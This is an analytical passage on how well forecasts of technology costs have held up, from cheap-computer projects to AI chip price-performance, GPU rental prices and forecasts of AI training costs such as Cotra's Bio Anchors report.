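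Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, tested whether the laptops in Peru's programme helped pupils learn. They compared 318 rural primary schools, some of which the government had chosen at random to receive laptops. After 15 months, the schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. Children used computers much more at school and at home, but their test scores in mathematics and language did not improve. The researchers found some signs of better general reasoning, which they call inconclusive.

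A longer study of the same programme, *Laptops in the Long Run* by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, followed 531 schools for ten years. It found no significant effect on academic performance or on whether pupils finished school or went to university. Pupils did become better at using computers. Their teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class. These schools therefore gained access to computers without the promised result, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the price of the hardware. The trials show only that handing out computers with little support for teachers achieved very little, not that computers are useless in schools.

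### The $500 network computer

In 1995 Larry Ellison, head of the software company Oracle, proposed a $500 computer with no disk that would fetch its programs and files over a network. In 1996 Sun announced one starting at $742 without a screen, and IBM offered another for about $700. These prices were 40% to 50% above Ellison's figure, a smaller miss than the $100 laptop's.

The network computer failed mainly because ordinary PCs got cheaper too. A typical PC cost about $2,000 when Ellison proposed his machine, which would have saved a buyer about $1,500. PCs under $1,000 were on sale in 1997, and some cost less than $500 by 1999. By then a buyer who chose a network computer saved little or nothing and couldn't work offline. The telephone modems that most homes used to reach the internet were also far too slow for a computer that had to download its software.

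Ellison's idea was sound. Google's Chromebooks, which also keep most programs and files on the network, sold for as little as $199 in 2012, and American schools bought millions of them. But he was wrong to forecast the price of one product without considering the falling price of its rival, and to assume a network that most customers did not have.

### The $25 Raspberry Pi

The Raspberry Pi met its target. In 2011 a group in Cambridge, England, promised a bare circuit-board computer for $25 and a better-equipped version for $35, because they worried that too few applicants for computer science degrees could program. The $35 board went on sale in February 2012 and the $25 board about a year later. Buyers had to supply their own screen, keyboard, power supply and memory card, so a child who owned none of these needed much more than $25. The promise is a weak test of forecasting because it was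 made only one or two years ahead, by the people building the machine.

The founders' forecast of volume was far too low. They had thought in terms of thousands of boards, and by 2024 they had sold over 60 million. They designed the machine for children who wanted to learn programming, but about 70% of the boards now go to companies, which build them into products and factory equipment. When chips ran short after 2020, the company gave priority to these business customers, and hobbyists often waited months or paid resellers well above the list price.

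Because of a memory shortage, the company raised prices in December 2025 and again in February 2026, taking the 16-gigabyte version of its newest board from $120 to $205. It kept one board at $35, which is about $25 in 2012 money. But $35 has bought only one gigabyte of memory since October 2021, down from two in 2020.

### Two sceptics and their quotations

Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saying in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers," though writers who think that experts underestimate computers often cite the remark. IBM traces the story to a stockholders' meeting in April 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described the launch of the IBM 701. The company had shown its plans to about 20 potential customers, hoping for five orders, and received 18. Its sales estimate, which was for one expensive model, was too low by a factor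 of 3.6. Intel's forecast for the Pentium, which is cited less often, was too low by a factor of about 20.

The other popular quotation is from Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker DEC: "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home." The evidence for this quotation is better, because David Ahl, a former DEC employee, recalled hearing Olsen say it at a 1977 meeting of the World Future Society in Boston. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central computer that would control the house's lights and doors. That explanation is convenient, since DEC came late to personal computers. No transcript has been found to settle what he meant, but on either reading he gave no price or date.

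## How fast are AI chips getting cheaper, and for which buyers?

The 49% yearly gain in Epoch AI's chip data mostly reflects what large companies paid for the newest hardware from 2023 to 2025. A small team renting an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, got no more computing per dollar in November 2026 than in July 2025. The data end just before a memory shortage pushed up the price of AI servers.

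### From 4.4 years to 1.7

Bergal (2019) found that the price-performance of graphics chips (GPUs), on which developers train most AI models, doubled every 4.4 years, the slowest estimate in a table that Epoch AI compiled in 2022. In its own study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Both rates were slower than the earlier trend reported by AI Impacts, in which computing power per dollar rose tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, or doubled about every 1.2 years. People often used that older trend to predict when the hardware for AI would become cheap.

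Much of the disagreement arises because people count different kinds of arithmetic. At the rates given in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), the price of computing falls tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations when the chip multiplies and adds in a single step. AI training consists largely of multiplying and adding, so the fastest rate is probably the most relevant to it.

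Estimates also depend on which chips are included. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that earlier studies gave too much weight to chips few people use. They looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. These trends imply that speed per dollar doubled about every two years.

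| Estimate | Price-performance doubles in | Hundredfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 5.1 years | 34 years |
| Bergal | 4.4 years | 29 years |
| Epoch AI 2022, 57 top GPUs | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 20 years |
| Epoch AI 2022, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 16 years |
| AI Impacts, ordinary processors | 2.32 years | 15 years |
| Epoch AI 2022, 91 GPUs at 16-bit | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 15 years |
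| Epoch AI 2022, 26 GPUs used for AI research | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 14 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | about 2.0 years | 13 years |
| Epoch AI 2026, weighted by spending | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | 11.5 years |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 years | 10 years |

Epoch AI's 2022 table also lists Moore's law and "Huang's law", which is named after Nvidia's chief executive and describes speed doubling every 1.08 years. Both laws describe speed rather than speed per dollar. Huang's law also includes gains from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that chips can't keep switching to shorter numbers, and that including these gains gives nearly double the rate they find.

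The newer estimates of how fast prices fall are mostly higher, but that isn't good evidence that the decline sped up, since the highest estimate in the table dates from 2020.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (2025) is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 (2016), a gain of 49% a year. The older trend of a tenfold gain every four years would have produced a 178-fold improvement over those nine years, so a forecaster who relied on it in 2016 would have been too optimistic by a factor of nearly five. Part of the 37-fold gain came from tensor cores, circuits built specifically to multiply grids of numbers, which Nvidia added in 2017, and a jump like that may not recur.

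### What the 49% measures

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold by the total spent on them. A chip that accounts for half the spending therefore gets half the weight in the result. The result can rise because chips improve or because buyers switch to better ones.

Suppose there are only two chips on the market. Chip A costs $10,000 and has a speed of 100, or 10 per $1,000. Chip B costs $30,000 and has a speed of 600, or 20 per $1,000. In one year buyers spend 90% of their money on A, and the average $1,000 buys a speed of 11. The next year they spend 80% on B, and the average rises by 64% to 18, although neither chip has changed in price or speed. A team with $20,000 can afford only A in both years, so each $1,000 it spends still buys a speed of 10.

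Those are peak speeds. If real programs reach half of A's peak but only 30% of B's, because B spends more time waiting for data, the average rises from 5.1 to 5.8, or 14%.

Epoch AI's data also show gains from switching to newer chips. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025, these two chips made up 79% of spending. After inflation, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 was only about 25% better value than one bought in early 2023.

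Because growth was so uneven, the estimated rate depends on how it is calculated. A line fitted through all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, but the first and last quarters alone give about 40%. Farmer and Lafond's random walk model would use the lower rate, which puts a hundredfold gain 13.6 years away instead of 11.5. The record is also very short. In their formula with independent shocks, uncertainty about the true rate accounts for more than three quarters of the error variance in a ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, does not give a longer-run price trend that a forecaster could use instead.

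Peak speed is a particularly poor guide for programs limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of about four years. Because release prices doubled every five years, bandwidth per dollar doubled only about once a decade by the first estimate, and more slowly by Epoch AI's.

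The 49% understates the gain for developers who can speed up training by using shorter numbers. The measure adjusts for the length of the numbers, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

### Better value at a higher price

A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, so a team that could just afford one P100 in 2016 can't buy a GB300 on the same budget. Companies that buy thousands of chips benefit from the 37-fold improvement, but small buyers do only if they can pay for part of a chip.

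Buyers also need more than the chip, because the newest data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight or more, whereas Epoch AI's prices cover only the bare card or module. An eight-chip server with B300s, from the same generation as the GB300, sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, gives US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. A small team with $1 million might be able to buy one server, with little left for electricity. A team with $100,000 could not buy a server, and a team with $10,000 could not buy a single H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025.

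In Epoch AI's series, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. The Google and Amazon ratios are based on those companies' own costs, while Nvidia's prices include a large margin. If an outside buyer had to pay more than about two and a half times Google's cost for a TPU v6e, the GB300 would be better value.

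This difference in pricing inflates the level of the series more than its growth rate. For Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, price-performance rose about 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for all chips.

Chinese buyers face the widest gap. In 2024 and early 2025 they could legally buy the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, which gave them about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. The US bans direct shipments of the B300 to China, so buyers there rely on smugglers. Freedom Bunker reports that the price of a smuggled B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million yuan ($3 million), which is 2.5 to 4 times the US price. The long-run trend would have made the server cheaper over that year.

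### What renters pay

Teams that can't afford to buy an AI chip can rent one by the hour, at a price that depends on the contract. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two series of rental prices for the H100. One, a composite index, combines prices from many providers and gives the largest cloud companies the most weight (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). It fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed within about ten cents of that until March 2026.

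One-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Between late 2023 and March 2026, the contract price fell by only about 21%, while the composite index fell by 58%. A forecast of H100 rental prices would therefore have depended on which series the forecaster extended.

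A team with $10,000 can't get the lower price, because a year's rent on a single H100 came to about $14,900 even at $1.70 an hour. It has to rent on demand instead. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a small buyer may have been unable to rent one at any listed price then.

Prices then became erratic. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn's H100 rental rate rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. By mid-October, transactions were at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The latest figure, for 28 November, is $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

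An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The next table assumes that a program achieves 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A badly tuned program could easily run at half that speed, which would halve all the FLOP figures.

| Date | Rent per hour | Hours for $10,000 | FLOP for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | 1,511 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | 3,571 | 5.1 × 10^21 |
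| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | 3,390 | 4.9 × 10^21 |

In November 2026, $10,000 rented an eight-chip H100 server for about 18 days, which provided roughly 2.2 times as much computation as the same amount bought in late 2023. Growth of 49% a year would have raised that to 3.5 times. The November figure may come from a different index, so the small drop since March means little.

Renting a newer chip doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper. On 28 November, a B300 cost $10.85 an hour, 3.7 times as much as an H100, so it was better value only for work it did more than 3.7 times as fast. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that H100s could still offer the best price-performance for training. The B300's price is also uncertain, since Freedom Bunker quotes $7.19 an hour from another price tracker for about the same week. At that price, the B300 would be better value for work it did more than 2.4 times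 as fast as an H100.

Posted prices show a similar split between new and old chips. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) finds that the median on-demand rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise reflects better hardware, because the mix of chips on offer changed.

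Small customers have often paid more than large ones for the same chip. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX charged smaller customers about $15 an hour for Blackwell chips until late November 2026, then cut this to $10 to $12, closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google had been paying. According to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says prices are now falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected clusters. He sells this capacity, so his account is not neutral, but if he is right, the market is moving in favour of small teams.

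### The memory shortage of 2025–26

AI companies' demand for chips also drove up the price of memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were on course to be four and five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by more than the extra cost of the parts. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent and raised the price of renting them.

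High-bandwidth memory also makes up a growing share of the cost of building an AI chip. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, relays an estimate of 30% to 40%, up from less than 20% two generations earlier. If the price of that memory doubled, the build cost would rise by roughly a third, though Nvidia could absorb some of the increase by accepting a lower margin. None of this appears in Epoch AI's series, which ends in 2025 and mostly gives each chip a single price for its whole time on sale.

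Consumers paid more too. The 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi went up by about 70% within a few months.

Memory prices in Farmer and Lafond's data normally fall by 36% a year, so a fivefold rise left the price nearly eight times higher than the trend implied. That gap equals about 4.6 years of normal progress and is larger than their simplest model's typical error over a decade. The jump is more than five times the yearly volatility they measured, which makes it practically impossible under that model. Contract prices for a single type of memory probably swing more than their long series does, but the rise is still a warning that the model's error ranges may be too narrow for sudden shortages.

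### Trend break or fluctuation?

The shortage looks more like a large fluctuation than a lasting change in the trend, though it is too early to be confident. If price-performance stayed flat through 2026 and then improved at its old rate, buyers could afford a given amount of computing a year later than the old trend implied.

The main reason to expect a fluctuation is that the causes can reverse. Manufacturers can build more memory factories and AI companies can cut their orders, whereas engineers found no way around the leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising. Some rents have already fallen. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, quotes an executive who saw rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall by 30% to 40% within weeks in late 2026. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

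Part of that fall may also be temporary. In November 2026 the US stopped Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad, and data centres in Southeast Asia began selling hardware they could no longer rent to those customers. Once other buyers have bought these chips, rents could rise again.

Hard disks are a reason for caution, because the slowdown in their price decline outlasted the 2011 floods.

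Experts have not predicted rents well. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. Within about a year, rents had risen instead. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing Ornn's data, reports that rents have risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200.

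Prices of futures contracts would show what traders expect. If a contract for an hour of H100 time in 2028 sold for far less than an hour today, traders would be betting that the shortage will pass. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two large exchanges plan to list such contracts but, as of November 2026, were still waiting for regulators' approval.

The best evidence would be several more years of Epoch AI's series, using the prices buyers paid for complete servers. One flat year would prove little, because the series was nearly flat for its first year and a half and then rose quickly. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, at the end of 2028 it should be about 3.3 times its late-2025 level, or 2.5 times at the bottom of Epoch AI's confidence interval. An increase to only 1.5 times that level would suggest a break in the trend, since it would mean growth of about 15%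 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 33 years.

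## How have forecasts of AI training costs turned out?

Forecasting training costs requires predicting both the price of computing and how much of it developers will buy. Forecasters have made large errors in both directions about the amount. Extrapolating the growth trend that OpenAI reported in 2018 would have overestimated the size of the largest training run of 2022 by a factor of about a thousand. In 2022, a group of skilled forecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost less than OpenAI had probably just spent on GPT-4. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts of prices and spending were within a factor of about three of the actual figures, but she badly underestimated how fast better training methods would reduce the computation needed.

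### The trend of 2012 to 2018

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth could continue for a while, because companies were designing chips for AI and learning to use more of them at once. But they wrote that cost would eventually limit it, and that past growth couldn't show how long the trend would last.

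A doubling every 3.4 months is an 11.5-fold increase each year. Chip prices have never fallen nearly that fast, so the cost of the largest run had to rise steeply. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), an article for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey estimated that this cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much someone was willing to pay and how quickly computing got cheaper.

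The trend ended much sooner. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Hadshar quotes a team of forecasters who calculated in 2022 that the largest training run of 2021 would have had to cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion to stay on trend. Training GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million.

Carey was right that the growth could not last, but it stopped before anyone had come close to spending the sums he considered, so affordability doesn't explain why it stopped when it did. His argument set an upper limit on how long the trend could continue, but included no estimate of what training would cost afterward. Some later readers treated the argument as a reason to expect little further growth.

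Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022). They calculated that on the old trend the most expensive training run would cost as much as the entire annual output of the United States by 2026. Their arithmetic is correct, since $4.6 million in mid-2020, doubled every 3.4 months, passes $25 trillion in about 76 months. But that trend had ended several years before they wrote. They concluded that AI developers could not rely on ever more computing for another decade. Developers have since kept increasing the computation in their largest runs by four to five times a year, which is less than half the old yearly factor but still far more than chip improvements alone would allow at constant cost.

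### Cotra's forecasts of price, spending and efficiency

In a 2020 report, Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review of the report, describes this as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a similarly powerful neural network with 2020 methods. She assumed that better methods would reduce this requirement each year, and looked for the year when a developer would be willing to pay for the remaining computation. Her best guess was a 46% chance that this would happen by 2050.

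Nobody can score that date yet, but her forecasts of the inputs for 2025 can be checked.

Cotra estimated that the largest unpublished training runs of 2020 used two to eight times the 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and cost $2 million to $8 million. By those estimates, a dollar bought about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP. She assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years, reaching 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025.

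The price of computing had fallen more slowly in the decade before Cotra's report than it had earlier, but she gave more weight to the older, faster trend because it had survived more than one change in the type of hardware. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for AI, with a factor of two from using 8-bit numbers and a factor of three from spending less on moving data. She considered her price forecasts the most "likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report, because she had not read the chip industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

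Cotra's forecast was accurate for renters. At $2.79 an hour, the composite price in July 2025, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed did 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That is about 6.4 × 10^17 per 2020 dollar, roughly a quarter more than she forecast. Her forecast was further off for companies that buy their own chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best chip provided 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, eight times her figure for 2025. If programs reach 40% of that, they get about three times her figure.

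**Spending.** Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. Two years later, these numbers looked far too high. The best-known models still cost about $10 million or less, and in 2022 Cotra herself lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025. (The comparison is a little unfair, because she was forecasting the largest run anywhere, including models that companies kept to themselves.)

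Epoch AI estimates that the computing cost of training rose from around $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to about $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was in 2020 dollars, so after adjusting for inflation it was too high by a factor of about three. Spending on the largest models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that pace a threefold gap closes in less than a year.

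Her forecast for the years after 2025 may be less accurate. She assumed spending would then double only every 2.5 years and eventually level off at about 1% of the output of the largest national economy. If current growth continues, actual spending will exceed her forecast during 2026.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. They also cited optimisation software that had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years. A colleague's summary of an older study gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

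Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving an image classifier's score but could not do the same for transformative AI, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her final assumption was that the computation needed would halve every two to three and a half years, an improvement of about 30% a year. Later estimates for language models are around 200% a year, so a developer can match the previous year's result with a third of the computation.

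| Input | Cotra's forecast for 2025 | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per 2020 dollar, rented | 5.2 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^17 | 1.2 times too low |
| Largest training run, 2020 dollars | $1 billion | about $320 million | 3 times too high |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | 3.7-fold | 243-fold | 65 times too low |

About 30% of the efficiency error, on a logarithmic scale, came from Cotra's decision to assume slower progress. The rest came from her source data, which showed a halving every 16 months. Without her adjustment, that rate would have given a 13-fold gain over five years, still 18 times too low.

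This error matters most to small teams, which have fixed budgets and so depend on how much it costs to achieve a given result. On Cotra's assumptions, that cost falls by a factor of 1.7 a year, so a hundredfold drop takes eight and a half years. If chips double in price-performance every two years and methods improve by 200% a year, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, and the same drop takes just over three years.

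### What 169 forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. They worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Three of the 172 questions were about computing:

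- What will one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) cost, at the lowest price for a widely used processor?
- How much will the computing for the largest AI experiment cost?
- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet have improved since AlexNet?

All three questions covered 2024 and 2030, and those about price and spending also covered 2050. The next table shows the answers on spending and efficiency alongside the Epoch AI figures that Hadshar compared them with in 2023.

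| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |

The costs are medians. The forecasters' ranges for growth come from comparing their low and high forecasts for different years, so they aren't true confidence intervals. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals. About a third of the experts who answered these questions specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

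Some of these medians looked too low almost immediately. If GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022, it had already exceeded the superforecasters' median for 2024. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, and their high forecast was $250 million. GPT-4.5 exceeded both five years early. In a separate comparison with Cotra's inputs, Hadshar concluded that the tournament's forecasts of computing per dollar and spending were already inaccurate by 2023 if Epoch AI's estimates were right. She found this striking because the forecasters had two more years of information than Cotra and were forecasting for an earlier date.

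The teams' written reasons help explain the low spending forecasts. One team wrote that training costs had "been stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suggested that companies had only been showing off and would soon spend more sensibly. Some argued that the old trend was unsustainable because it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, citing an AI Impacts note that was probably Carey's. One team thought that a shortage of text would hold back language models and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the tournament closed, using roughly 35 to 50 times as much computation as was used for Chinchilla.

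The forecasters who expected higher spending mostly followed Cotra. They argued that rich companies were competing for a valuable product and that the spending was still small compared with their budgets. This turned out to be the better argument, though in October 2022 four years of nearly flat costs were evidence against it.

The question about efficiency may be impossible to score. It relied on measurements by Hernandez and Brown, whose last entry dates from May 2019, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted a new result to the public page. Extending Hernandez and Brown's trend would have given a 382-fold improvement over AlexNet by 2024, and even the experts' high forecasts implied slightly slower growth. Expecting slower progress may have been reasonable for image classifiers, which might have little room left to improve, but language models improved much faster.

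The tournament's organisers published a first check of its accuracy in 2025, when 38 of the questions had known answers. Their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports no outcomes for the three computing questions, so the evidence against the cost forecasts comes from Epoch AI's estimates. Forecasters were also too pessimistic on other AI questions. On three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

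Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but didn't beat extending the trend. This supports using trends, though the result depends on which trend is chosen. The largest training run around 2024, GPT-4.5, cost about $400 million. Extending the trend reported in 2018 would have given $200 billion, 500 times too high, while extending the flat costs of the following years would have given roughly $10 million, 40 times too low. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was 11 times too low.

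When Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts into a model by Epoch AI, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065, mainly because they expected spending to grow more slowly. When asked directly, the same forecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of such AI by 2070, so they must have doubted the model itself as well as its original inputs.

### Crox's report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. In Davidson's model, AI systems gradually speed up AI research. John Crox compared its inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies most of Crox's criticisms to Cotra's model too.

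The comparison uses effective compute, which is the computation in a training run times the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the figures Alexander uses, the computation in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. He says that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, ignored that training runs were getting longer, and "got killed on algorithmic progress".

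Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. He gives the same number for the actual growth in computation alone, so he may have copied it from the wrong row. Crox puts the growth that Davidson's model assumed at about 2.5-fold a year and the actual growth at about 12-fold.

The settings in Davidson's model support the lower number. Spending on training grows about 1.9-fold a year, methods improve by about 25% a year, and chips at first improve very slowly, which together give roughly 2.4-fold yearly growth. Calling Davidson's forecast "close" is too generous, at least on computation. Crox estimated 2.5-fold yearly growth in spending and 35% to 60% yearly improvement in chips, which together make the available computation grow about twice as fast as Davidson assumed. Algorithmic efficiency was Davidson's largest error, accounting for a little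 under 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in computation and efficiency, based on Epoch AI's numbers, moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He calls this second change the more debatable of the two. Alexander reports 2030 as the model's date for human-level AI but mentions only the correction with Epoch AI's numbers.

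### One bad input, or a bad method?

Alexander argues that Cotra was right that AI would improve smoothly as developers used more effective compute, and that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. He thinks the crude guesses about brains and evolution mattered less, because the model covers about twelve orders of magnitude and a faster growth rate compounds over that whole range.

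A rough calculation supports part of this. A trillionfold increase takes 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only two and a half years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

Alexander seems wrong to treat Cotra's compute requirement as a minor matter. It could easily have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten, since her anchors ranged up to 10^45 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, cutting the requirement 5,000-fold alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, slightly further than correcting the growth rates did. The requirement also can't be checked against an outcome. Alexander judges the corrected forecast by how well it matches what people now expect, and those people may share the same mistake.

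Critics of Alexander's defence object to the method. They argue that multiplying several rough guesses works well if each is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an error of less than fivefold. But if one guess has no real connection to the answer, they say, averaging it with others only conceals the problem. Their main example is the evolutionary estimate, which consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. This shows that the evolutionary estimate had little effect on the result, but it isn't evidence that the most plausible estimate is right.

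These critics also credit much of the recent progress to AI models that use more computation on each answer, which Cotra's forecasting model didn't include. Alexander agrees that this was a real change around 2024 but thinks it is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

The blogger nostalgebraist had argued earlier that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption mattered less than the criticism implied over the five years to 2025, when cheaper chips accounted for only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. The criticism is stronger over thirty years, because spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for that long. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing the model's most important weakness, which was that its efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

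Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the model two years after Cotra published it. He correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices and efficiency would improve. Alexander agrees that using ranges instead might have revealed how much the forecast depended on efficiency. Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by what is now a typical median forecast date.

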